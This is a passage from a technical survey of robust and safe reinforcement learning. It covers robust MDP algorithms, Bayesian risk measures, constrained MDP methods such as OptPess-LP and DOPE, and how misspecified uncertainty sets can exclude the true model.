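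Russel and Petrik's own method does not require the uncertainty set to contain the true distribution. A pessimistic agent needs only a lower bound on its value, so it is enough that the set's worst member is no better than the true distribution for the value function the agent uses. In a simulated invasive-species management problem, this gave bounds almost twice as tight as those from ordinary Bayesian confidence sets, and the bounds never failed. Russel and Petrik used data collected in advance, so the agent did not have to explore.

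### Optimistic until the evidence turns bad

*Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lim, Xu and Mannor, 2013) starts from optimism. In its setting, an opponent controls the transitions from some state-action pairs and can choose any probabilities in U(s, a) on each visit. The remaining pairs follow fixed but unknown probabilities. The agent knows the sets but not which pairs the opponent controls, and it observes only the next state. A standard robust planner would assume that the opponent controls every pair.

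The algorithm, OLRM, keeps a list of suspect pairs, which is empty at first. For a suspect pair, it computes the pessimist's value over U(s, a). It values every other pair at

r(s, a) + Σ p̂(s′) V(s′) + T √( (2/N) log(2SATk²/δ) )

where p̂ is the observed frequency of each next state, T is the length of an episode, N is the number of visits to the pair and k counts the policies so far. The last term is the optimism, and it shrinks with more visits. The agent follows the resulting policy until the visit count of some pair doubles or a pair fails a test.

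The test adds up the values the agent predicted for the next state over all n visits to the pair, and subtracts the values of the states that actually followed. The pair becomes suspect if the difference exceeds

5T √( nS log(4SATτ²/δ) )

where τ is the total number of steps so far. Only a shortfall in value counts, so an opponent that changes the probabilities harmlessly passes. A pair with steadily bad outcomes also passes, because the predictions come from updated frequencies and soon fall to match.

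The test is slow. With ten-step episodes, five states, three actions, δ = 0.05 and a million steps so far, the threshold is about 680√n. If a pair kept falling 5 points short of its predictions, it would fail only after about 18,500 visits, at a cost of about 93,000 points. But because the threshold grows as √n, the loss an opponent can cause without failing the test also grows only as √n, which is the usual cost of learning fixed probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret after m episodes is therefore of order

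S T^(3/2) √(Am)

up to logarithmic factors, the same as if there were no opponent. The benchmark is a policy that knows which pairs the opponent controls and all the fixed probabilities. Lim and colleagues could not use the best policy in hindsight, because no algorithm can guarantee vanishing average regret against it when the opponent is this free.

Their main example shows how an optimistic agent without the test can fail. In their experiment, action 1 guarantees an average of 0.18 per step, action 2 leads to a state X, and action 3 leads to a state Y. At first the opponent is benign, and the agent spends M steps on each of actions 2 and 3, earning 0.25 per step. The opponent then sends the agent from X to Y, and from Y to a region that earns 0.01. The agent takes action 2 for another M steps.

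By then, half of its data on Y are good and half are bad, so it values Y at (0.25 + 0.01)/2 = 0.13. Half of its visits to X led to 0.25 and half led to Y, so it values X at (0.25 + 0.13)/2 = 0.19. That is still above 0.18, so it stays with action 2, which now earns 0.01. It averages 0.17 over the 3M steps, so its regret is 0.03M, which grows linearly. The agent assumed that what happens at Y does not depend on how it got there, but every visit to Y through X ended badly.

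Lim and colleagues simulated this example. UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm without the test, collected less reward than the benchmark policy. Their algorithm collected more than the benchmark because of the reward it gained while the opponent was benign. A planner that treated every pair as hostile did poorly.

In OLRM, the agent becomes more pessimistic as it gathers evidence. It plans for the worst only at state-action pairs where it has already lost reward, and it never stops doing so at those pairs. This suits an agent that can tolerate those first losses, but not one that a single bad outcome could destroy.

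### A set that moves without shrinking

Derman and colleagues start from caution instead. Their agent has a prior over the transition probabilities, updates it by Bayes' rule, and builds a posterior uncertainty set of all distributions within ψ of the posterior mean. It computes the worst-case value Q of each action over this set, then takes the action with the highest

Q + ζ√w

where ζ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution for each action. The quantity w is an upper bound on the posterior variance of Q, and it satisfies what the paper calls the uncertainty robust Bellman equation:

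w(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² Σ π(a′|s′) p̂(s′) w(s′, a′)

Here γ is the discount factor, π is the current policy and p̂ is now the expected worst-case probability of each next state. The local term ν is at most a constant divided by the number of visits to the pair. The equation passes uncertainty backward, so the agent also favors actions that lead to poorly known pairs several steps later.

More data shrinks w but not the set, because Derman and colleagues keep ψ fixed. Re-optimizing it after every posterior update would be too hard to compute. If ψ is 0.2 and the values of the next states range from 0 to 10, the worst case moves a probability of 0.1 from the best state to the worst. That lowers the value by 1 at every step, however much data the agent has. In the deep-learning version, the set neither shrinks nor moves, because it is a fixed list of models, such as 15 randomly drawn pole lengths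 in a pole-balancing task.

The improvements in their experiments must therefore come from exploration. In one test, a simulated rover crossed a 10-by-10 grid with a failure probability of 0.005 per step. A robust learner whose models had failure probabilities between 0 and 1 never reached the goal. A learner with the same kind of model list plus the exploration term reached the goal and was less sensitive to higher failure rates than the non-robust learners. It is unclear how long this advantage would last, because in theory the exploration term vanishes with enough data and leaves the worst-case policy for the fixed set.

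### Risk measures that fade with data

Bayesian risk formulations let the pessimism itself fade. They replace the worst member of an uncertainty set with a risk measure over the posterior, commonly conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst fraction α of cases, such as the worst 10 percent.

An average over the worst cases depends on whether the cases are possible models or possible returns. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a version that ranks the possible models by expected return and averages over the worst of them. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply the measure to the total return, which reflects chance as well as uncertainty about the model. If an action returns 10 or 0 with even odds, and the agent knows the odds, the first measure gives 5 and the second gives 0, and more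 data can't change either value. The second may suit an agent that gets only one attempt, but only the first becomes ordinary planning as the agent learns.

In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) show that a risk-averse Bayesian agent tends to underestimate the true value, by an amount that grows with its risk aversion and shrinks as data arrive. Their algorithms have regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps. In *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) object that the regret analysis needs an extra exploration bonus. The bonus is largest for state-action pairs with few visits, so the agent may be least cautious about the pairs it knows least about.

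An agent can also find the right degree of pessimism by trial and error. In *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism* (2021), Moskovitz and co-authors used a bandit algorithm to choose among a few preset degrees, based on how much the return improved from episode to episode. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objects that the bandit gets only one signal per episode, so it can compare only a few settings, and that a quick improvement in return seems to be a poor guide to how well the agent learns overall. On two simulated walking tasks, moderate pessimism helped, but the bandit did not find it. The paper's alternative adjusts the pessimism after every optimization step to cancel the estimated bias in the agent's values. Pessimism in this line of work mostly corrects for neural networks that overestimate values, so its level need not fall steadily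 as data accumulate.

### From a low quantile to a high one

Song and colleagues, writing in May 2026, use a single number to cover the whole range from pessimism to optimism. Their agent computes

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ q_α( Σ P(s′) V(s′) ) ]

where P is uncertain and q_α is the α-quantile over its posterior. A level α below 0.5 makes the agent pessimistic and a level above 0.5 makes it optimistic. Suppose an action succeeds with an unknown probability, and the agent starts with a uniform prior.

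| Data | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 8 successes in 10 tries | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 80 successes in 100 tries | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The columns converge without any change in α. Song and colleagues prove that for a fixed policy, the average shift at a pair with n visits is about z σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value and z is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution (−1.28 for α = 0.1 and 1.28 for α = 0.9). But an agent with α = 0.1 and an alternative worth 0.5 would never collect the data in the second row, so α has to rise.

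Their agent updates its posterior and its policy after stretches of random length that average 1/(1 − γ) steps. At update k, it sets the level for each state-action pair to

α = max{ 1 − δ · (visits to the pair / average visits per pair) · ln(2k)/√k, α_min }

and counts an unvisited pair as having one visit. The designer chooses the floor α_min and the sensitivity δ, which here is not a failure probability. With δ = 1 and a floor of 0.2, the levels are as follows.

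| Update | Pair with a tenth of the average visits | Pair with average visits | Pair with five times the average visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The schedule makes the agent explore by ending caution first at the pairs it knows least. Caution lasts longest at the pairs it knows best, where it has little effect. Song and colleagues argue that caution still comes first because visit counts are fairly even at the start, but this depends on δ. If there are 12 pairs and the agent spends its first 20 steps on one of them, the level for the other 11 at the second update is 1 − 0.38δ. That is 0.62 with δ = 1, which is already mildly optimistic, and 0.24 with δ = 2.

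Regret against the best policy for the true environment grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. Regret against the best cautious policy, which would be optimal under the current posterior with every level at the floor, grows at the same rate. Both bounds hold on average over environments drawn from the prior, which is weaker than a guarantee for each environment. A larger δ makes the agent more cautious early on and increases the first bound.

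The method reduces the risk of acting on poor estimates, but it offers much less protection than a worst-case set and does not certify safety. Song and colleagues prove that, with posterior probability at least (1 − α)^S, the computed value of a fixed policy is a lower bound on its true value in every state, where S is the number of states and α is the level used in all of them. With 16 states and α = 0.2, this guaranteed probability is only 3 percent. The real probability may be much higher, but a 90 percent guarantee would require α = 0.0066.

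Song and colleagues tested the method in two kinds of environment, with 100 runs each. In RiverSwim, the agent starts at one end of a chain, where it can collect a reward of 0.005, and has to reach the far end for a large reward. With six states, a fixed level of 0.1 kept the agent near the start, while 0.5 did better. With ten states, fixed levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all left it near the start. The agent therefore needed some optimism, not just an absence of pessimism, to cross the longer chain. With the adaptive schedule, it reached the far end sooner than with posterior sampling (the Thompson sampling described earlier) and had lower regret.

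The second environment was a 4-by-4 frozen lake with a shortcut that dropped the agent into a hole with probability 0.7 or 0.9. Each attempt to climb out succeeded with probability 0.2. The adaptive agent and the fixed-level agents all had lower regret than posterior sampling, which sometimes drew a model in which the shortcut looked safe. Among the fixed levels, 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but 0.1 could do worse than 0.3, so too much caution could increase regret here too.

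The adaptive agent's policies also generally had the highest value at the 10 percent quantile of the posterior. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because each agent is scored on its own posterior. An agent with more data on the relevant states can score higher without being more cautious.

### A margin that should not shrink

An agent may face an opponent as well as a lack of data, and *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats these problems separately. Its algorithm, RH-UCRL, uses the same set of plausible models to choose the agent's policy by its best-case result and a simulated opponent's policy by the worst case for the agent. As the set shrinks, the best-case and worst-case estimates approach each other, but the agent still has to plan for the opponent.

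Many researchers use nearly the same equations for a problem in which the set must not shrink. An agent trains in one environment, such as a simulator, and will later work in another that may differ. The set contains all transition probabilities within a distance ρ of the training environment's. The agent doesn't know the training environment's probabilities at first, so it has to learn where the center of the set is. The radius ρ is the designer's assumption about how much the deployment environment could differ from the training one, and training data contain no information about that.

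Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, make this visible in a simple update rule. In their set, nature follows the training environment with probability 1 − R and otherwise can send the agent anywhere. After each step, the agent moves its cost estimate for the action toward

c + γ[ (1 − R) V(s′) + R max V ]

where c is the cost of the step, V(s′) is the expected future cost from the state that followed and max V is the future cost from the worst state. With R = 0.1, the worst state has a weight of 0.1 in the first update and still has it in the millionth. Wang and Zou prove that the estimates converge to the optimal worst-case costs, not to the optimal costs in the simulator. They assume that a given policy collects the data and keeps visiting every state and action.

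An agent that has to explore for itself needs a measure of regret. *ORVIT* (2025) and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) both use

Regret(K) = Σ [ V*(s₁) − V^π(s₁) ], summed over K training episodes

where V* is the best achievable worst-case value, V^π is the worst-case value of the policy used in that episode, and both use the same fixed radius. An agent with no regret by this measure can still give up reward in training forever. Suppose one option pays 0.5 and another pays 1 with a probability that the agent knows to be exactly 0.55 in training. With a radius of 0.1 the worst case is 0.45, so the agent takes the first option and loses 0.05 per round on average. If it will keep acting in the training environment, this loss is pure waste. If deployment could lower the probability to 0.45, the loss is the price of protection.

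These agents are pessimistic about deployment and optimistic about training. In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate the worst-case value over the uncertainty set. They then add a bonus that shrinks as 1/√n with n visits and is the only part of the calculation that reflects a lack of data.

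Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) claimed the first regret bound for this problem, of order √K, in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP*. Their motivating example was a supplier who sees feedback only from its own system, while its clients keep their deployment details private. Two later groups found errors in the proof. One of them, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), showed in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that no algorithm can achieve such a bound in general.

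Their counterexample has a good state with a reward of 1 per step and a bad state with a reward of 0. In training, the agent starts in the good state and never leaves it. In the worst deployment, it falls into the bad state with probability ρ. One of two actions there is more likely to lead back, but the agent has never seen the bad state and can only guess which. If ρ = 0.1 and the two actions lead back with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 under the training dynamics, a wrong guess lowers the expected reward by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per three-step episode. More training does not help, so regret grows linearly with K. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this ignorance would be harmless because a state that never occurs can't affect the agent's reward.

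Learning becomes possible if some state has a worst-case value of zero whatever the agent does, such as a robot broken beyond repair. The worst deployment then sends the agent there, where it has no useful decision left to learn. Under this assumption, Lu, Zhong and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

√( min{H, 1/ρ} H²SAK )

for episodes of H steps. A larger radius makes learning easier by this bound. With 20-step episodes and ρ = 0.5, the agent needs about a tenth as many episodes as with ρ = 0.

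He and colleagues replace that assumption with a ratio C, which measures how much more often any state can occur in the worst deployment than in training under the same policy. For three common kinds of set, their algorithm's regret grows as √(CK), and no algorithm can improve on this dependence. If a state occurs in 1 of 1,000 training episodes but in 1 of 10 episodes in the worst deployment, C is at least 100, and the agent may need 100 times as many episodes for the same accuracy. A larger radius tends to raise C, so more robustness can make learning harder when there is no state of zero value.

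In one of their simulations, all the robust policies outperformed a non-robust one once the deployment environment differed from training by more than 0.6 on the paper's scale. This advantage would disappear if the designer let ρ shrink with the number of training episodes, because after a million episodes the agent's model of the simulator would be almost exact and the agent would have almost no protection against differences between the simulator and deployment. The designer would need data from deployment to justify a smaller radius.

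## Seeking reward optimistically under pessimistic safety limits

When an agent has a single score, more optimism means less caution. If the designer measures reward and safety separately, the agent can use the same uncertainty set to be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety. SafeOpt does something similar when it looks for high scores among settings certified as safe. Reinforcement learning researchers have extended the idea to whole policies.

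### A limit on expected cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, every action has a reward r and a separate cost c, such as energy use, both between 0 and 1. The agent acts in episodes of H steps and looks for the policy that solves

maximize E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ C

where the sums run over one episode and C is the limit. A policy is called safe if its expected cost is at most C.

The best policy may have to act at random. Suppose an episode has one step, one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the other has neither, and the limit on expected cost is 0.5. The best policy is to choose each action with probability 0.5. Working backward from the last step no longer finds the best policy, because how much cost the agent can incur in one state depends on how much it incurs in others. Researchers instead solve a linear program whose variables w(h, s, a) are the probabilities of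 being in state s and taking action a at step h. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these variables, and dividing each w(h, s, a) by the sum of w(h, s, ·) over all actions gives the policy.

An agent that doesn't know the rewards, costs and transition probabilities can estimate each policy's reward using the most favorable model in its uncertainty set and the policy's cost using the least favorable one. If the set contains the true model, every policy whose estimated cost is within the safety limit is safe, and the agent never underestimates a policy's reward. At first, however, the set may be so wide that no policy meets the limit. The agent therefore needs a policy that the designer already knows to be safe, with a cost some margin below the limit.

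### How a safe policy makes room for exploration

Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the safe policy costs 0.2. A new policy has an estimated cost of 0.4 with an error bonus b, so it could cost as much as 0.4 + b. If the agent uses the new policy with probability w and the safe one otherwise, its expected cost is at most

0.2(1 − w) + (0.4 + b)w,

which stays within the limit if w is at most 0.3/(0.2 + b).

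| Error bonus b | Highest possible cost of the new policy | Largest weight w | Safe episodes per use of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The agent can therefore try a policy before it knows that the policy is safe, and each try reduces b. Suppose b starts at 1 and is 1/√n after n tries, while the estimate stays at 0.4. The agent can use the new policy every time after 100 tries, with about 32 episodes of the safe policy in between. If the safe policy had a cost of 0.45, the agent would need about 190 of those episodes, because their number is inversely proportional to the margin, which would be 0.05 instead of 0.3.

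Mixing also shows why the reward estimate needs a larger bonus than the cost estimate. Suppose the best policy earns 1 and costs 0.5, while the safe policy earns nothing. With a cost bonus of b, the best policy's weight can be at most 0.3/(0.3 + b), so the mixture earns b/(0.3 + b) less than the best policy. Adding κb to the best policy's estimated reward raises the mixture's estimate by 0.3κb/(0.3 + b), which makes up for the loss if κ is at least 1/0.3, or about 3.3. In general, the reward bonus must be at least the cost bonus multiplied by the difference in reward and divided by the margin.

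### OptPess-LP

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, proposed an algorithm called OptPess-LP. Before each episode, it averages past observations to estimate rewards, costs and transition probabilities. For a state-action pair with n visits at a given step, it uses an error radius β = √(Z/n), where Z = log(16S²AHK/δ) for S states, A actions, K episodes and a failure probability of δ. With m as the safe policy's margin, it then adjusts the averages r̂ and ĉ:

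reward: r̂ + [1 + HS + 4H(1 + HS)/m] β

cost: ĉ + (1 + HS) β

The 1 in the cost formula covers error in the cost itself. The HS term covers error in the transition probabilities, because each of the S probabilities could be wrong by β, and arriving in the wrong state can raise the remaining cost by as much as H.

The agent next computes a pessimistic estimate of the safe policy's cost. If this estimate is at least halfway between the policy's true cost and the limit, the agent runs the safe policy. In the example, the halfway point is 0.35, so the agent keeps running the safe policy until that policy's bonus falls below about 0.15. When the estimate is below the halfway point, the agent uses a linear program to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. It runs that policy for one episode and updates its estimates. The agent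 never computes the mixture of the safe and best policies, which appears only in the proof, to show that the linear program has a good enough solution.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs is safe, but the penalties are very large. Suppose a problem has three states, two actions, six steps per episode, a cost limit of 3 and a safe policy whose cost is 0.6, with K = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05. After 10,000 visits to a state-action pair, the penalty is still 0.94 per step, although no true cost exceeds 1. By these formulas, the agent would leave the safe policy only after about 220,000 visits to each pair that policy uses.

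### How DOPE narrows the penalty

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2022), in *DOPE*, gave each possible next state its own radius,

√(4p̂(1 − p̂)L/n) + 14L/(3n),

where p̂ is the estimated probability of that next state and L is again a logarithmic term. If B is the sum of these radii over all next states and β is the radius for the cost itself, DOPE's adjustments are

cost penalty: β + HB

reward bonus: (H/m)(3β + HB).

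The factor H/m is the one from the mixing argument, since two policies can differ in reward by at most H.

OptPess-LP allows the same error for each of the S next states, so its total error allowance is proportional to S. In DOPE, the main part of B is proportional to the sum of √p̂ over the next states, which is at most √S because the probabilities add up to 1. With 100 equally likely next states, √p̂ is 0.1 for each, and the sum is 10 instead of 100. The penalty, the bonus and the regret bound all shrink by a factor of √S.

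DOPE's linear program optimizes over the transition probabilities as well as the policy, using the most favorable probabilities in the uncertainty set. This stays safe because the cost penalty already covers the gap between any model in the set and the true one. Bura and colleagues say this second source of optimism offsets the pessimism about cost. The added optimism probably helps in practice, but the factor of √S in the bound comes from the narrower radii.

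DOPE runs the safe policy for a fixed number of episodes, on the order of S²AH⁴/m², after which the program is guaranteed to have a solution. If moves in the three-state problem always succeed, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the safe policy passes DOPE's cost check after about 5,700 visits per pair.

In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) found a small error in DOPE's proof. The proof requires that the penalty never grow, but DOPE's radii depend on the estimated probabilities, so the penalty can grow when an estimate changes. Using a bound that depends only on the number of visits fixes the proof without changing the order of the regret. Their algorithm, DOPE+, reduces the penalty further by using the variance of the remaining cost, where DOPE allows for the largest possible change in that cost at every step. The variance sums to at most 2H² over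 an episode, while DOPE's approach gives H³.

| Algorithm | Order of regret after K episodes | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (no pessimism about cost) | H² S √(AK) | grows as √K |
| OptPess-LP | (H³/m) √(S³AK) | none |
| DOPE | (H³/m) S √(AK) | none |
| DOPE+ | (H^2.5/m) S √(AK) | none |

The bounds leave out logarithms and terms that don't grow with K.

### What simulations have shown

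Bura and colleagues compared these algorithms, except DOPE+, in three simulated problems with 20 runs each. In one, a wireless station sends video to a device whose buffer holds up to 20 packets. A fast service delivers a packet with probability 0.9 per step, and a slow service does so with probability 0.1. The agent tries to keep the buffer from running empty while using the fast service at most 5 times per 10-step episode on average.

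DOPE and OptPess-LP never broke the limit in any problem, while OptCMDP did. In the streaming problem and an inventory problem, OptPess-LP was still losing reward at a constant rate when the runs ended, as its large penalties would suggest. DOPE's regret slowed to square-root growth after its initial phase. OptCMDP earned more reward than DOPE in these two problems, so staying within the limit reduced reward.

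Yu and colleagues ran DOPE and DOPE+ for 200,000 episodes of 30 steps on a modified three-state problem. Averaged over five runs, DOPE+ had lower regret, and neither algorithm broke the limit.

Bura and colleagues computed the safe policies for their tests by solving the true problem with a limit at most a fifth as high as the real one. This requires knowing the true model, so the policies were better than a designer could usually expect. Bura and colleagues also found that less conservative safe policies reduced regret slightly.

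### Finding a better safe policy

In all these bounds, a safe policy with a small margin permanently raises the regret. Zuo and Stradi showed in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (October 2026) that the agent can avoid most of this increase by first looking for a safer policy. Before each episode, their algorithm, MA-OPS, randomly chooses between the known safe policy and a candidate, using the weights from the mixing example. It computes an optimistic estimate of the largest margin any policy could have and a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's margin. When the candidate's estimated margin is at least half the estimated largest margin, the candidate becomes the new safe policy.

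If ρ is the largest margin any policy has, regret is of order

√K/ρ + 1/(mρ).

With all other factors set to one, m = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes, this is 11,000, compared with 100,000 for a bound of √K/m. The result holds even if an opponent changes the rewards in every episode, as long as the average costs stay fixed.

Zuo and Stradi also proved that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve on this dependence on K, m and ρ, except by logarithmic factors. For the second term, they consider two actions, only one of which has the large margin. A policy that is safe in either case can choose these two actions with a combined probability of only about m/ρ. Each try yields information of order ρ², so the agent gains only about mρ of information per episode and needs about 1/(mρ) episodes to tell the actions apart.

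Another extension covers problems with too many states to list. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) assume that rewards, costs and transitions are linear in d known features. Their algorithm is the first for this setting to combine regret of order √K, safety in every episode and computing time independent of the number of states. It runs the safe policy only while the uncertainty about that policy's cost exceeds half the margin, and the number of times this happens grows only logarithmically with K. The regret bound is of order √(d⁵H⁸K)/m. With ten features, ten steps and a margin of 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about 100 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, so for now the result mainly shows that such learning is possible.

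### Without a known safe policy

If the agent knows only that some safe policy exists, its first policies may break the limit. Liu and colleagues designed a second algorithm for this case. It tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√k with the episode number k, and it raises a penalty on cost whenever the estimated cost exceeds the tightened limit. Total violation then stays below a constant, however long the agent learns. That constant can be large, because the tightened limit may be impossible to meet for on the order of H⁴S³A/m² episodes. For the three-state problem, this is about 12,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

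The total also lets episodes under the limit offset episodes over it. An agent that alternates between policies with costs of 0.2 and 0.8 under a limit of 0.5 has zero total violation, although half of its policies are unsafe. Yu and colleagues prefer to add up only the excesses. By that stricter count, *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) keeps the total nearly constant by using safety margins that shrink over time. Its regret bound is of order K^(5/6), which is 100,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √K. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead confines violations, with high probability, to an initial estimation phase.

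### Why a single episode can still exceed the limit

A policy that is safe in this sense can still produce very costly episodes. If an episode costs 10 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, its expected cost is 0.5, which meets the limit in the example. The mixing rule can add to this problem. In the first row of the table, the new policy's true expected cost might be 1.4. The expected cost before the coin toss is 0.5, but the quarter of episodes that use the new policy would have an expected cost almost three times the limit. The simulations above measured violations by each policy's expected cost, so they don't show how costly the worst episodes were. Bura and colleagues warn that their method gives no guarantee for individual runs, and that even rare bad states could trip the breakers in a power system.

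An agent can reduce this risk by tracking the cost it has already incurred. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes SOOPER, an algorithm that starts from a cautious policy trained on earlier data or in a simulator. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, it switches to the cautious policy. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, SOOPER would allow an action with an estimate of 3 but would switch if the estimate were 5.

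To improve its policy, SOOPER trains in a learned model where the episode ends at the switch to the cautious policy, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would still collect. The agent therefore learns to avoid the switch whenever it can safely collect more reward without it. Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER was safer and collected more reward than competing methods on two sets of benchmarks, and they also tested it on real hardware. The formal guarantee still concerns expected cost, and it requires a known limit on the kernel norm of the dynamics, which engineers usually can't derive. The experiments used neural networks instead.

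A stricter approach sets a limit for every step, so low costs at one step cannot offset excess costs at another. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) does this, but its algorithm allows some violations while it explores. Limits on every step can also be too strict for the task. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which can safely use a lot of energy for a short time as long as its battery doesn't run out.

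## Sets that shrink around the wrong model

Nearly all the safety guarantees so far, from tubes to cost limits, require the uncertainty set to contain the true model, which it does only if the designer's assumptions are correct. An agent is misspecified when its assumed model class or noise bound does not include the truth. It still narrows its set and relaxes its margins, but without a valid reason to be more confident.

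### A noise bound that is slightly too small

A scalar system follows x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with a true value of a = 0.5. The designer assumes that the noise w never exceeds 0.8 in size, but it can reach 0.95. When the state is 10, each observation keeps only the values of a within 0.08 of 0.5 + w/10. If the first noise value is 0.95, the remaining interval for a is [0.515, 0.675], which excludes the true value.

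| Second noise value | Second window | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | [0.51, 0.67] | [0.515, 0.67] |
| −0.95 | [0.325, 0.485] | empty |

The two observations in the first row agree, so they don't reveal the error. No value of a fits both observations in the second row, so at least one assumption must be false.

The set excludes the true value as soon as one noise value exceeds 0.8 in magnitude, but it becomes empty only when the largest and smallest noise values differ by more than 1.6. The next table shows how often each outcome occurs if the noise is uniform between −0.95 and 0.95 and the state is 10 at every observation.

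| Observations | Set contains the truth | Set excludes the truth but is not empty | Set is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| 5 | 42% | 40% | 18% |
| 10 | 18% | 34% | 48% |
| 20 | 3% | 12% | 85% |

The contradiction may also never appear. If the noise ranges from −0.6 to 0.95, its total range of 1.55 is narrower than the assumed 1.6. The set then shrinks toward [0.515, 0.52], and no amount of data at a state of 10 makes it empty. If this noise is uniform, its average is 0.175, and at a state of 10 a constant push of 0.175 has the same effect as raising a by 0.0175. At −10 the same push has the effect of lowering a, so observations there would expose the error. A disturbance proportional to the state would stay hidden at every state because, as Brändle and colleagues point out, no data on states and inputs can distinguish it from a different parameter.

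The size of the error also depends on the state. A noise value of 0.95 leaves the true a outside the window by 0.15/|x|, which is 0.015 at a state of 10 and 0.15 at a state of 1. At a state of zero, the agent sees the noise directly and discovers at once that the bound is wrong. States near zero are therefore best for checking the noise bound, although large states are best for learning a.

A designer can produce this gap between 0.8 and 0.95 simply by overlooking sensor error. Suppose the disturbance stays below 0.8, but the sensor can be wrong by 0.1. The error in the new reading can add as much as 0.1 and the error in the old one as much as 0.5 × 0.1, which brings the total to 0.95. *Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) illustrates how ignoring measurement noise can leave several possible true parameters outside the set. The remedy used for linear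 systems is to enlarge the set to allow for sensor errors, and the paper extends it to errors that pass through a nonlinear function.

### What happens to the guarantees

Suppose the agent holds the false set [0.515, 0.67] and is again at state 10. It cancels the midpoint with an input of −5.925 and calculates that the next state will have a magnitude of at most 1.575, but the real next state can be −1.875. If the limit on the magnitude were 1.7, the agent would accept this input as safe even though it can break the limit.

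The proof of recursive feasibility no longer applies either. Because the sets are nested, no later update can restore 0.5. If the set becomes empty, the planner has no models to plan for, and the system may be far from any state where a backup controller is safe.

### Statistical learners settle on the closest model

Methods without a hard noise bound can still converge to the wrong answer, although they don't produce an empty set in this way. In the example with noise between −0.6 and 0.95, the least-squares estimate converges to 0.5175. Its 95 percent interval narrows around that value and typically excludes 0.5 after about 25 observations.

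A Bayesian agent's posterior can also shrink around the wrong model. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that, under regularity conditions, the posterior shrinks to the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how much worse a model predicts the data, on average, than the true distribution does. The posterior can also have the wrong width. In the paper's example, the agent estimates the mean of normal data, assuming a variance of 1 when the true variance is σ². Its interval has a half-width of z/√n, where z is 1.96 for 95 percent, but the correct half-width is zσ/√n. If σ = 2, the supposed 95 percent interval contains the true mean only 67 percent of the time, and if σ = 10, only 16 percent. More data does not change these rates, because both widths shrink at the same rate.

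There may not be a single closest model. Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that the posterior ends up confined to a set that can contain several points, and that it need not converge within that set. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two equally wrong models, a 40 percent and a 60 percent chance of heads. After 100 tosses, a typical difference between the number of heads and tails is ten, which favors one model by about 58 to 1. After 10,000 tosses, a typical difference is 100, which favors one model by more than 10^17 to 1. The difference changes sign infinitely often, so the agent will repeatedly become almost certain of one model and later almost certain of the other.

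If the agent acts on what it learns, its actions affect which model fits best. With a constant push of 0.175, the best-fitting value of a is 0.5175 at a state of 10 but 0.675 at a state of 1. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study such agents and note that their actions sometimes never settle.

### The Rohrs example

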